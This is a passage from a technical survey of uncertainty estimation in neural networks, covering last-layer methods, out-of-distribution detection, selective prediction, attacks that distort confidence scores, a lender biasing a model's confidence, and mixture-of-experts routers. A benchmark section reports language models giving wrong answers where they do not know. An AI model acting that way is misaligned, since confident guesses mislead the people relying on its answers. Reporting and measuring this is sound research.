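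The theorem covers networks with random weights, in the limit where the number of examples and the width of every layer grow in proportion. When the layers are very wide relative to the number of examples, both kernels can reach the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per example. The last layer does worse only when the examples vastly outnumber the neurons in each layer. The neural tangent kernel can still reach the minimum in that regime, but the conjugate kernel cannot, and its free energy grows without limit as the label noise approaches zero.

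That regime is common. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 last-layer features, while ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, or about 625 per feature. Wilson and colleagues therefore checked whether the disadvantage persists after training. In networks trained on synthetic data, small tables and two image datasets, the free energy of the last layer started above that of the full linearisation but ended below it.

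This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. After training, the network's errors on the training data are close to zero, so the first term of F nearly vanishes and the comparison depends on the log-determinant. The neural tangent kernel is the conjugate kernel plus a term that cannot be negative, so under the same settings its log-determinant is never lower than the conjugate kernel's. The last layer would therefore have the better F even if its variances were too small. The theorem is also limited, because it assumes that the labels are random numbers unrelated to the inputs.

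Wilson and colleagues obtain plausible weights by adding random noise to the trained weights and refitting the linearised model by gradient descent. They fit it to the training labels in regression and to the trained network's own outputs in classification. Weight combinations that the data determine return to nearly the same values each time, while the others stay near their random starting points. The uncertainty estimate is the spread across repeated runs, usually ten.

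In the last layer, this procedure depends on some combinations of features being nearly absent from the training data. If there were more examples than weights and no such gaps, every run would eventually reach the same solution and the spread between runs would vanish. Wilson and colleagues show that trained networks do have many nearly unused combinations, along which gradient descent makes almost no progress before it stops.

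The last layer had the lower average negative log-likelihood on seven of nine regression datasets, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. For classification, the uncertainty score was the variance of the top softmax probability. The researchers measured its AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones and from predictions on unfamiliar images. The table gives their results for ResNet-50 on three datasets, the last of which (SVHN) contains photographs of house numbers.

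| Training data | Method | AUROC, wrong answers | AUROC, unfamiliar images | Time | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten | 0.920 | 0.909 | 47 h 50 min | 14.2 |
| | All weights | 0.906 | 0.896 | 7 min 36 s | 22.0 |
| | Last layer | 0.922 | 0.896 | 34 s | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.797 | 46 h 57 min | 14.4 |
| | All weights | 0.770 | 0.792 | 7 min 23 s | 22.2 |
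| | Last layer | 0.826 | 0.838 | 33 s | 10.8 |
| SVHN | Ensemble of ten | 0.847 | 0.925 | 17 h 32 min | 16.1 |
| | All weights | 0.910 | 0.922 | 1 h 32 min | 63.6 |
| | Last layer | 0.915 | 0.904 | 5 min 21 s | 12.5 |

Wilson and colleagues rate the ensemble as the strongest method overall, but the last-layer method often came close and sometimes did better, in a tiny fraction of the time. On ImageNet, where an ensemble needed too much computation to run, the last-layer method took 10.7 hours instead of 22 and used 14.8 gigabytes of memory instead of 66.1. How much time and memory it saves depends on the size of the network. With LeNet, a very small image classifier, the last-layer method was slower, partly because it made more passes over the data.

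They also attached a classifier to GPT-2 and trained it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.842 with all the weights and 0.823 with only the last layer, a difference within the variation over five runs. Using only the last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for all the weights. This is the study's only test on a language model, and it doesn't cover unfamiliar text or text generation.

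The average differences in AUROC over all eight combinations of image classifier and dataset were below 2%. But the full linearisation was better at detecting unfamiliar images in seven of the eight with mutual information as the uncertainty score, and in six with variance. One might expect uncertain features to matter most on such images, so the earlier layers may add a little there.

### Whether the features themselves are certain

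Wilson and colleagues infer from their results that epistemic uncertainty comes from how the network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that the last layer is a good place to measure this uncertainty, which may have arisen in earlier layers.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) proves that a network needs only n random biases (constants added to its neurons' inputs) to represent essentially any distribution over n outputs. Across eight datasets and four ways of approximating the posterior, the study found no systematic benefit from making all the weights random. In one small network, a distribution over the weights of the first hidden layer represented uncertainty just as well as a distribution over all the weights. This is more plausibly because different layers can produce similar spreads of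 predictions than because the uncertainty comes from the first layer, as the reasoning of Wilson and colleagues would imply. Success with one layer therefore does not show that the others are certain.

Linearisation also limits what the comparison can detect. The full version lets the features change, but only slightly and in a straight line from their trained values. A network trained from a different random start may learn quite different features. Ensembles include such differences, which may partly explain their strong results, although ensembles also differ from the linearised methods in other ways.

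Showing that uncertainty lies only in how the last layer uses the features would require a more direct test. For example, researchers could train several networks, compare their features on the same inputs, and check whether differences between the features predict errors that the last-layer variance misses.

### The case for including earlier layers

Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the uncertainty that earlier layers cause. Their method adds an approximation of the missing part without storing a matrix for the whole network. It uses the training data to find the matrix A that best predicts the earlier-layer gradients from the last-layer features:

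g(x) ≈ A h(x)

Substituting this into the variance formula, with a prior precision of 1, gives

v(x) = h(x)ᵀ [(1/σ²) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) h(xᵢ)ᵀ + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹]⁻¹ h(x)

An ordinary Bayesian last layer has I in place of (I + AᵀA)⁻¹. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove that the new variance is never smaller than the ordinary one, because AᵀA is positive semidefinite. Their theorem does not show that the larger variance is more accurate.

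The formula also narrows the disagreement, because it describes a last layer whose prior covariance is I + AᵀA instead of I. In the two-weight network above, A is 2, so the prior variance becomes 5, the value that made the last layer match the full network. The method is therefore still a last-layer calculation, but the earlier layers widen its prior more in some directions than in others.

On five regression datasets, this wider prior lowered the negative log-likelihood compared with an ordinary Bayesian last layer, for example from 3.39 to 3.10 on one about the strength of concrete. With networks trained on red wines, the AUROC for recognising white wines as unfamiliar rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Because rescaling the variances does not affect AUROC, this increase must come from a change in their relative sizes. AUROC improved less for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, rising from 0.88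 to 0.91 for house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100 images. The classifier's ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.029.

The largest gain came in a task where a program repeatedly chooses among five actions, one of which gives a high reward only in rare situations. A program whose predictions are overconfident stops exploring before it finds those situations. At the hardest setting, the wider prior reduced regret (the reward lost by not choosing the best action) from 55.8 to 21.8 on a normalised scale.

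The variational Bayesian last layer, another method in the same comparisons, complicates the argument for modeling uncertainty in earlier layers. It also restricts uncertainty to the final weights, but learns their distribution during training. It reached a regret of 24.4 on the hardest setting and an AUROC of 0.95 on the wine test, close to the new method on both. Its results on the regression datasets were less consistent. A last-layer method can therefore do much better than the ordinary version without explicitly modeling uncertainty in the earlier weights, though training with this method may also change the features.

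The two 2026 papers compare different methods on different networks, which may explain part of their disagreement. Wilson and colleagues compare the last layer with the full linearisation, on networks as large as ResNet-50 and GPT-2. In their benchmark tables, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compare an ordinary last layer with an improved one but omit the exact full linearisation. Their regression networks have two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Tuning may also contribute. In their regression tests, Wilson and colleagues tuned the overall scale of each method's variance on separate validation data, which can correct a last layer that is uniformly too confident. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues describe tuning the noise variance instead.

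Neither paper settles how much information the last-layer features leave out. The matrix A can only reproduce the part of the earlier-layer gradients that those features predict, so two inputs with identical features always get the same variance. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the neural tangent kernel in their networks, which suggests that little information is lost. They acknowledge that this is not proof, because the last-layer features may not cover those directions.

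A compromise is to use every layer but count some more than others. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Network* (2024) multiplies each layer's gradients by a factor that grows exponentially with depth, on the grounds that gradients from deeper layers better indicate epistemic uncertainty.

### Noisy labels or scarce data

Linearisation can also help explain why a prediction has high variance. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, consider how much a prediction would change if the network had learned from a different sample of training data. The change could be large because the training examples near the input have noisy labels or because there are few of them. Both are sources of epistemic uncertainty, since noisy labels make the weights harder to determine, but they call for different remedies.

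In a linearised network with a squared-error loss, a small change in training label i changes the prediction at x by aᵢ(x) times as much, where

aᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ F⁻¹ φ(x), with F = Σⱼ φ(xⱼ) φ(xⱼ)ᵀ + λI

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the influence of example i on the prediction. If every label has independent noise with the same variance, the variance of the prediction is that noise variance times the sum of the squared influences. Nodet and George call this estimator Ho, for homoscedastic, and use the network's mean squared training error σ̂² as the noise variance:

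Ho(x) = σ̂² Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²

Their other estimator, HeC3, allows the noise to differ between examples. It adds up the squared changes in the prediction that would result from leaving out each training example in turn:

HeC3(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)² uᵢ², with uᵢ = eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the network's error on example i. The leverage hᵢ, equal to aᵢ(xᵢ), measures how strongly the example's own label pulls the network's prediction toward that label. Dividing eᵢ by 1 − hᵢ gives the error the linearised network would make on the example if it had not trained on it. This avoids retraining the network once for every example.

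The ratio HeC3/Ho is an average of the uᵢ², weighted by squared influence and divided by σ̂², so it compares the noise near x with the noise in the whole dataset. Suppose the two-feature example above is part of a larger dataset with σ̂² = 1, whose other data points use other features. Let uᵢ² be 9 for the 100 data points along the first feature, whose labels are noisy, and 1 for the 4 along the second.

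| Input | Influence of each similar example | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3/Ho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the first feature (many noisy labels) | 1/101 | 0.0098 | 0.088 | 9 |
| Along the second feature (few ordinary labels) | 1/5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |

The input with few similar examples has the higher variance by both estimators. The ratio picks out the input with noisy labels, even though its 100 examples keep its total variance fairly low.

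Nodet and George first tested the estimators on a curve with a known formula, where they could retrain the network 100 times on new samples or new labels. When the noise was equal everywhere and the examples covered the inputs well, both estimators matched the variance across the retrained networks. When they concentrated the noise in one region, Ho was too low there and too high elsewhere, while HeC3 stayed accurate. Where examples were rare, Ho matched the effect of new labels but severely underestimated the effect of a whole new sample.

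They then used MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). In each run they grouped the ten original classes at random into two new ones, removed one original class from the training data and randomly labelled another. In one Fashion-MNIST run, for example, bags were missing and trousers had random labels. The HeC3/Ho ratio identified test images from the noisy class with an AUROC of 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.97 on MNIST. Missing classes were harder to identify. Ho had an AUROC of 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.80 on MNIST, and HeC3 was almost the same. Results for the missing class also varied widely between runs on Fashion-MNIST.

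In a further experiment, the researchers continued training each network after either correcting the noisy labels or adding the missing class, and recorded which test images changed from wrong to right. The ratio predicted which images would benefit from corrected labels with an AUROC of 0.94 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.91 on MNIST. For added data, the best AUROC from either estimator or their ratio was 0.70 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.81 on MNIST. An engineer could therefore use the ratio with some confidence to choose which labels to check, but it would be a weaker guide to where new data are needed. HeC3 itself responds to both causes, and Nodet and George leave fully separating them to later work. They derived the estimators for squared-error loss, so they trained their classifiers as regression models, without the usual softmax loss.

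Nodet and George's tests on CIFAR-10 add evidence on the last layer. They ranked images by uncertainty and used AUROC to measure how well the ranking detected wrong predictions. They did this with a ResNet and with a vision transformer, which processes an image in patches.

| Method | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| HeC3, last layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |
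| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Ho, last layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The last layer did worse in every case, contrary to the findings of Wilson and colleagues, even though the all-layers version used an approximation that ignores interactions between layers and the last-layer version did not need one. The size of the gap depended heavily on the estimator: for the ResNet, it was 0.18 with Ho but only 0.04 with HeC3, using the same last-layer features. Much of the last layer's poor result with Ho therefore came from the assumption of equal noise rather than from information missing from the features.

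## Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

Inputs from the missing classes that Nodet and George found hard to detect are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the training data. If the training examples follow a distribution p(x, y) and the new inputs follow q(x, y), any difference between p and q is a distribution shift. Gawlikowski and colleagues mention plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought, although their species names still apply. A bird shown to a cat-and-dog classifier is a harder case because none of the available labels is right.

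The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not sharp. He et al. note that an input with few training examples near it can count either as out-of-distribution or as a case of poorly determined weights. Either way, the system should output a higher uncertainty, but it often doesn't.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large family of classifiers becomes more confident as inputs become stranger, instead of spreading probability more evenly across the classes. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear operations, as many convolutional image classifiers are, is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within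 each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The scaled input moves along a straight line away from zero. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave a region and later return to it, and since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. From then on, the logit of class j is

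zⱼ(αx) = α vⱼ·x + aⱼ

where vⱼ and aⱼ are the region's fixed coefficients. If class k has the largest vⱼ·x, its softmax probability is

p_k(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp[−α(v_k − vⱼ)·x − (a_k − aⱼ)])

with the sum over all the other classes. Each exponent falls in proportion to α, so the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 100%. With two classes, equal constants and (v_k − vⱼ)·x = 0.5, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.92 at α = 5 and 0.999 at α = 14. The only exceptions are ties for the largest vⱼ·x, which almost never occur in a trained network.

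Rescaling the logits does not solve the problem. Halving them all only moves the point at which the example reaches 0.999 from α = 14 to α = 28. Rejecting inputs with low softmax confidence does not help either, since these inputs have high confidence.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. The scaling pushed pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers forced the values back into range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

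The theorem does not cover transformers, whose attention and normalisation are not piecewise linear. Normalisation also limits the logits. In a transformer with 768 numbers per token, it gives the final vector a length of about √768, or 28, before any learned rescaling. If the unembedding rows of two tokens differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by at most 28. This limit is weak, because a difference of 28 puts the probability of the likelier token, relative to the other, within a trillionth of 100%.

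Other designs avoid the problem. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples:

z_k(x) = Σᵢ c_kᵢ exp(−γ|x − xᵢ|²)

Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits, and therefore the probabilities, are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated how far away the input must be for this to hold. With ten classes, γ = 1 and coefficients whose differences between any two classes total at most 10, every probability is within 0.01 of 0.1 when the input is at least 2.2 units from the nearest training example.

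A ReLU network can also have an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitably designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks this class dominates the original ones far enough from the data. For example, its score could grow with the square of the input's scale, while the ordinary logits grow only linearly. A Bayesian last layer can also limit confidence, because the variance of its logits grows with the square of the scale.

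Hein and colleagues instead changed the training, mixing noise images into the data and penalising the network for high confidence on them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a version of this method lowered the average confidence on new noise images from 0.83 to 0.10 without increasing the error rate on ordinary images. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.85 to 0.98. For CIFAR-100 images, which show similar kinds of objects to CIFAR-10, it stayed at about 0.85. Training on noise helped with inputs that look nothing like the training data, but not with new kinds of animals and vehicles.

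### Distance in feature space

A feature-space detector ignores the logits and checks whether the network's internal features for an input resemble those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis method from the disentanglement benchmark described earlier is a common version. It computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class and a shared covariance matrix Σ, then scores a new input by its squared distance from the nearest class:

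M(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or fit a probability density to the training features and flag inputs where the density is low. Engineers usually set the threshold using familiar data, for instance at the score that 5% of familiar inputs exceed.

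Suppose the features have two dimensions, with cats centred at (0, 0) and dogs at (6, 0), and each class has variance 4 in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second. If the two classes are equally common and have Gaussian features, the difference between their logits is half the difference between the input's squared Mahalanobis distances to the two centres.

| Features of the input | Squared distance from cats | Squared distance from dogs | Softmax confidence in "cat" |
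|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.82 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 25 | 0.99 |

The input at (2, 0) is a fairly ordinary cat, while the one at (0, 2) is four standard deviations from the centre of the cat class. Softmax gives the input at (0, 2) more confidence because the logit difference does not depend on the second dimension, which does not help to separate cats from dogs. A distance-based detector can use that dimension.

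The detector can flag an unfamiliar input only if its features differ from those of familiar inputs. Training a classifier to separate cats from dogs does little to preserve any other information. Suppose the network's features depend on ear shape and snout length but not on feathers or wings. A bird whose head produces the same ear and snout values as a cat's then gets the same feature vector, h(bird) = h(cat). This failure, called feature collapse, prevents any detector that reads only h from telling the two apart, however sophisticated its density model.

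Collapse is usually partial. Wilson and colleagues computed uncertainty scores from the last-layer features of ordinary ResNet-50 networks. The scores were usually higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, so the features had kept much of the relevant information. Unfamiliar images can be much harder to detect when their classes resemble the training classes, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 images. Collapse could explain this difficulty, but so could a poor choice of score.

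### Constraining the layers

To prevent collapse, engineers can restrict how much each layer shrinks or stretches the distances between inputs. The aim is a pair of bounds on the features of any two inputs x and x′:

L₁|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂|x − x′|

The lower bound stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same features, while the upper bound keeps tiny changes to the input from causing large changes in those features.

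Residual networks make both bounds fairly easy to get. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input, so its output is F(x) = x + g(x). If g never changes by more than c times the change in its input, for some c below 1, then

(1 − c)|x − x′| ≤ |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ (1 + c)|x − x′|

This holds because F(x) − F(x′) equals x − x′ plus the change in g, which is at most c times as long as x − x′. The change in g can shorten or lengthen the difference but cannot cancel it.

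Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g by capping the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. During training, the software repeatedly estimates this value and, when it is too large, scales the matrix down to bring it back to the limit. ReLUs never increase distances, so the product of the limits for the matrices in a block is a limit for g. A gradient penalty instead adds a term to the loss when the features respond too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. This pushes the network towards satisfying the bounds at the training examples but does not guarantee them elsewhere.

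The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, one block can multiply distances by anything from 0.5 to 1.5. For ten blocks, the range widens to between 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The network may preserve distances much better than this, but the bounds don't guarantee it.

Image classifiers also reduce the number of values as they process an image. ResNet-50 typically takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and ends with 2,048 features. Any continuous function from so many dimensions to so few must send some different inputs to the same output. The lower bound can therefore hold only for some pairs of inputs, or only in layers that keep the full size.

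Even if a network preserved every distance between inputs, those distances might not reflect the differences that matter. Moving a photograph of a dog three pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values but not what the photograph shows, while a small tumour on a scan may change only a few dozen. A good classifier ignores the shift, which means shrinking the distance between the two photographs. A detector attached to an earlier layer, where the network has discarded little information, faces the same difficulty because the features there still contain many irrelevant differences.

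### Rejecting uncertain inputs

A system that can measure uncertainty, even imperfectly, can decline to answer when it is high. In selective prediction, the system accepts inputs with an uncertainty score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person or a more expensive model. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted inputs

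Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Its engineers sort the scans by uncertainty and consider four thresholds.

| Coverage | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Selective risk | Right predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 90% | 900 | 45 | 5% | 45 |
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 120 |
| 60% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 306 |

Rejecting the most uncertain tenth of the scans halves the error rate. Further rejections remove fewer errors per scan. Lowering coverage from 80% to 60% removes 14 errors but also sends 186 correctly classified scans to a radiologist. If the uncertainty score were unrelated to the errors, the selective risk would stay near 10% at every threshold.

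The best threshold depends on how much an error costs relative to a review. If an undetected error costs as much as five reviews and reviewers make no mistakes, the total cost at 80% coverage is 20 × 5 + 200 = 300 reviews. It is 325 at 90% coverage and 430 at 60%. If an error costs as much as twenty reviews, 60% coverage is the cheapest of the four.

These figures hold only while new scans resemble the ones the engineers used to choose the threshold. Suppose they choose 80% coverage, and then 100 of the next 1,000 scans come from a new type of scanner. The classifier gets all 100 wrong, but the system accepts 40 of them because their uncertainty is below the threshold. The other 900 scans behave as before, with 720 accepted and 18 of those wrong. The system now accepts 760 scans, of which 58 are wrong, so the selective risk has risen from 2.5% to 7.6%. Coverage has fallen only from 80% to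 76%, a drop that a hospital monitoring the rejection rate might not notice.

### How often language models guess

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tests this with factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" that counts only the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

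hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

In autumn 2026, in 59% of the cases where OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did not know an answer, it gave a wrong one instead of abstaining, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The model was set to maximum effort, which allows it the most computation. The rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

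The measure doesn't account for how much a model knows. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest is wrong on 12% of all questions. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest is wrong on only 2.4%, but leaves more than half unanswered. In selective prediction terms, the first model has high coverage and high risk. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate on the test, at 8%, so a low rate does not require much knowledge.

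Models from more than one company guess. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its description suggests, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model that guesses often may still have an internal measure of its uncertainty, but the signals that drive abstention may have too little effect on its answer.

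### Attacks that change only the confidence

If a system rejects uncertain inputs, attackers can target its confidence estimates. An ordinary adversarial attack makes small changes to an input so that the network predicts the wrong label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that changes the network's confidence without changing any predicted labels. It moves correctly classified images toward the boundary between classes, which lowers their confidence, and misclassified images away from it, which raises theirs. If a change to an image would alter its predicted label, the method tries a smaller one. Accuracy stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not detect the attack.

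The researchers tested this on classifiers trained on ImageNet. Their main measure was selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, which equals the overall error rate for a score that ranks images at random. For the attacks in the table, the attacker could not see inside the target network and designed the changes on other networks. No pixel value changed by more than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

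| Target and uncertainty score | Overall error | Average selective risk before | Average selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 24.0% | 7.0% | 43.7% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s, attacked with ResNet-50s | 22.4% | 6.4% | 27.9% |
| Same ensemble, attacked with other architectures | 22.4% | 6.4% | 18.2% |
| MobileNetV2, softmax | 28.2% | 9.0% | 23.7% |
| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout | 28.2% | 9.5% | 21.3% |

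For the single ResNet-50, the score became much worse than random. With full access to the network, the attacker raised the average selective risk to 55.5%, compared with about 58% if every wrong prediction were ranked above every right one, the worst possible case. The ensemble was more robust than the single network, and more so when the attacker used different architectures. Dropout helped only slightly.

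The attacker needs to know which predictions are wrong, or have another model that can judge this well, but Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers would not need this information. For example, someone who wanted to bankrupt a lender could raise the confidence of every "approve" prediction and lower the confidence of every "reject".

### Which readout points resist an informed attacker

Galil and El-Yaniv's attack also worked on SelectiveNet, which has a separate output head trained to decide which inputs to reject. In one version of the network, the error rate among accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.67% to 7.7% when the attack targeted the rejection head, and to 8.3% when it targeted the softmax score. The two outputs share most of their layers, so a change to the input that distorts one can also distort the other.

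Networks designed to express uncertainty are also vulnerable. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested four Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible class probabilities instead of a single set of probabilities. It measured how well high certainty identified correct predictions, using the area under a precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On unaltered handwritten digits, all four models scored above 99. Under attacks meant to change the predicted label, the scores were still at least 96 at a moderate attack size (0.5) but between 44 and 69 at four times that size. On a second dataset, called Segment, they fell to between 32 and 54 at a size of only 0.2. Part of the decline comes from the measure itself, which falls when an attack leaves fewer correct predictions.

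A detector that scores perfectly on ordinary test inputs can also fail when attacked directly. Hein and colleagues found that the simpler form of noise training gave a CIFAR-10 classifier an AUROC of 1.00 for recognising noise images. When they searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, the AUROC fell to 0.03. A second form of training used such worst-case images from the start and kept the AUROC at 0.999, even though the test attack was stronger than the training attack. This training gave less protection against adversarial changes to real photographs, where the AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance. The corresponding figure for house numbers was 0.78.

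Galil and El-Yaniv did not test feature-space detectors, but nothing obvious protects these from attack. The distance M(x) is a smooth function of the input in most places, so an attacker who knows the detector can search for small changes to the input that reduce the distance and keep the desired label. In ResNet-50, the attacker can adjust 150,528 pixel values and has to match only 2,048 features. In a 2017 paper cited by Hein and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

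The upper bound L₂ on a network's layers offers some protection, because an attacker must change the input by at least r/L₂ to move the features by a distance r. With the ten constrained blocks above, L₂ is about 58, so moving the features by 10 units requires an input change of length at least 0.17. But changing every one of 150,528 pixel values by 0.005 gives a length of 1.9, more than ten times as much, so the guarantee in this example still permits attacks that no one would see. A useful guarantee would need a much smaller L₂, which might prevent the network from learning its task well.

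With several readout points, an attacker must satisfy more conditions at once. This should help most when the readouts come from networks that differ, as the results for ensembles suggest. Detectors on the same network may fail together, as SelectiveNet's rejection head and softmax score did.

People can check a random sample of the accepted predictions, a defence that does not depend on the network's own scores. An attacker who can influence which inputs the system accepts still cannot control which of them the reviewers draw. In the hospital example, a sample of 100 accepted scans would contain about 2.5 errors in normal conditions and 7.6 after the new scanners arrived. With errors this rare, a single sample of 100 could easily mislead, so the hospital would have to combine several. Reviewers would detect an attack as severe as the one on the ResNet-50 much sooner. The checks cost money,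 and they reveal a problem only after the system has issued some wrong predictions.

### When the owner lowers the confidence

A model's owner may also distort its confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender alters its model to be uncertain about them, so the system sends them through a slow and demanding review. Regulators see few outright rejections, and the model's accuracy does not reveal the change.

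In principle, the owner can do this very precisely. The researchers prove that anyone who controls a network's weights can add neurons that detect inputs in a chosen range and shift their logits, while leaving the output for all other inputs unchanged. Their practical method is simpler. The owner continues training the model as usual on most people, but for the targeted group replaces the correct label with a nearly even distribution that slightly favours the right answer. With C classes, the target probability of the correct class is

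ε + (1 − ε)/C

and each of the others gets (1 − ε)/C. For a loan model with two outcomes and ε = 0.2, these are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still predicts the right outcome, but with a confidence of only about 0.6, and any threshold above that will reject the applicant.

Rabanser and colleagues applied this to a public dataset of loans. They targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the dataset. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the change and 93.7% after. In an image classifier with 20 classes, they targeted willow trees with ε = 0.15, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.19. Accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%.

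The gap between accuracy and confidence reveals what the owner did. If these applicants were truly hard to predict, a confidence of 0.6 would go with an accuracy of about 60%, not 94%. An auditor can therefore run the model on labelled reference data and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin, as when calculating expected calibration error (ECE). For the willows, the gap in the affected bin was 0.58.

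The overall ECE is less reliable. In the willow experiment it rose from 0.066 to 0.182. Willows make up only 1% of the images, and changing the confidence of 1% of the predictions can shift the ECE by at most 0.02. The extra training must therefore have changed the confidence on other images too, unless the test data contained a larger share of willows than the dataset does. A more careful owner could avoid this side effect and raise the ECE much less. The audit that Rabanser and colleagues propose suits such cases better because it checks every bin separately.

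An owner could also cheat by showing the auditor false confidence scores. To prevent this, the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove the scores came from a particular model without revealing its weights. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference example on a laptop. For a ResNet-50 that predicts ages from photographs, the researchers estimated that it would take 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

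A model can fail the audit without any bad intent by its owner, since many models are poorly calibrated by accident. A discriminatory model can also pass if the reference data include too few people from the targeted group, and detection became less reliable as the researchers removed such examples. Averaging within a bin can also hide a problem. If a bin at confidence 0.6 contains 100 targeted applicants with an accuracy of 94% and 100 others with an accuracy of 26%, its average accuracy is 60% and the gap is zero. An auditor who suspects discrimination would have to calculate the gap separately for each group that the owner might want to exclude.

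## Uncertainty in the router of a mixture-of-experts model

The measures of uncertainty described so far use a network's outputs, weights or features. In a mixture-of-experts model, we can also measure uncertainty in the routers, which select different weights for different tokens. The design is now common. Li and Wicker (2026) found in *Variational Routing* that all 18 open models in the top fifty of LMArena, a public leaderboard, were mixtures of experts.

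### How a router selects experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's usual MLP with N separate ones, called experts. The router is normally a single matrix W. For a token with vector u, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It computes one logit for each expert, l = uW.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.
3. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and ignores the rest.
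4. It runs the selected experts and adds their weighted sum to the residual stream:

output = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(u), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i and gᵢ is its weight. Many models compute the weights by rescaling the selected experts' probabilities to sum to one.

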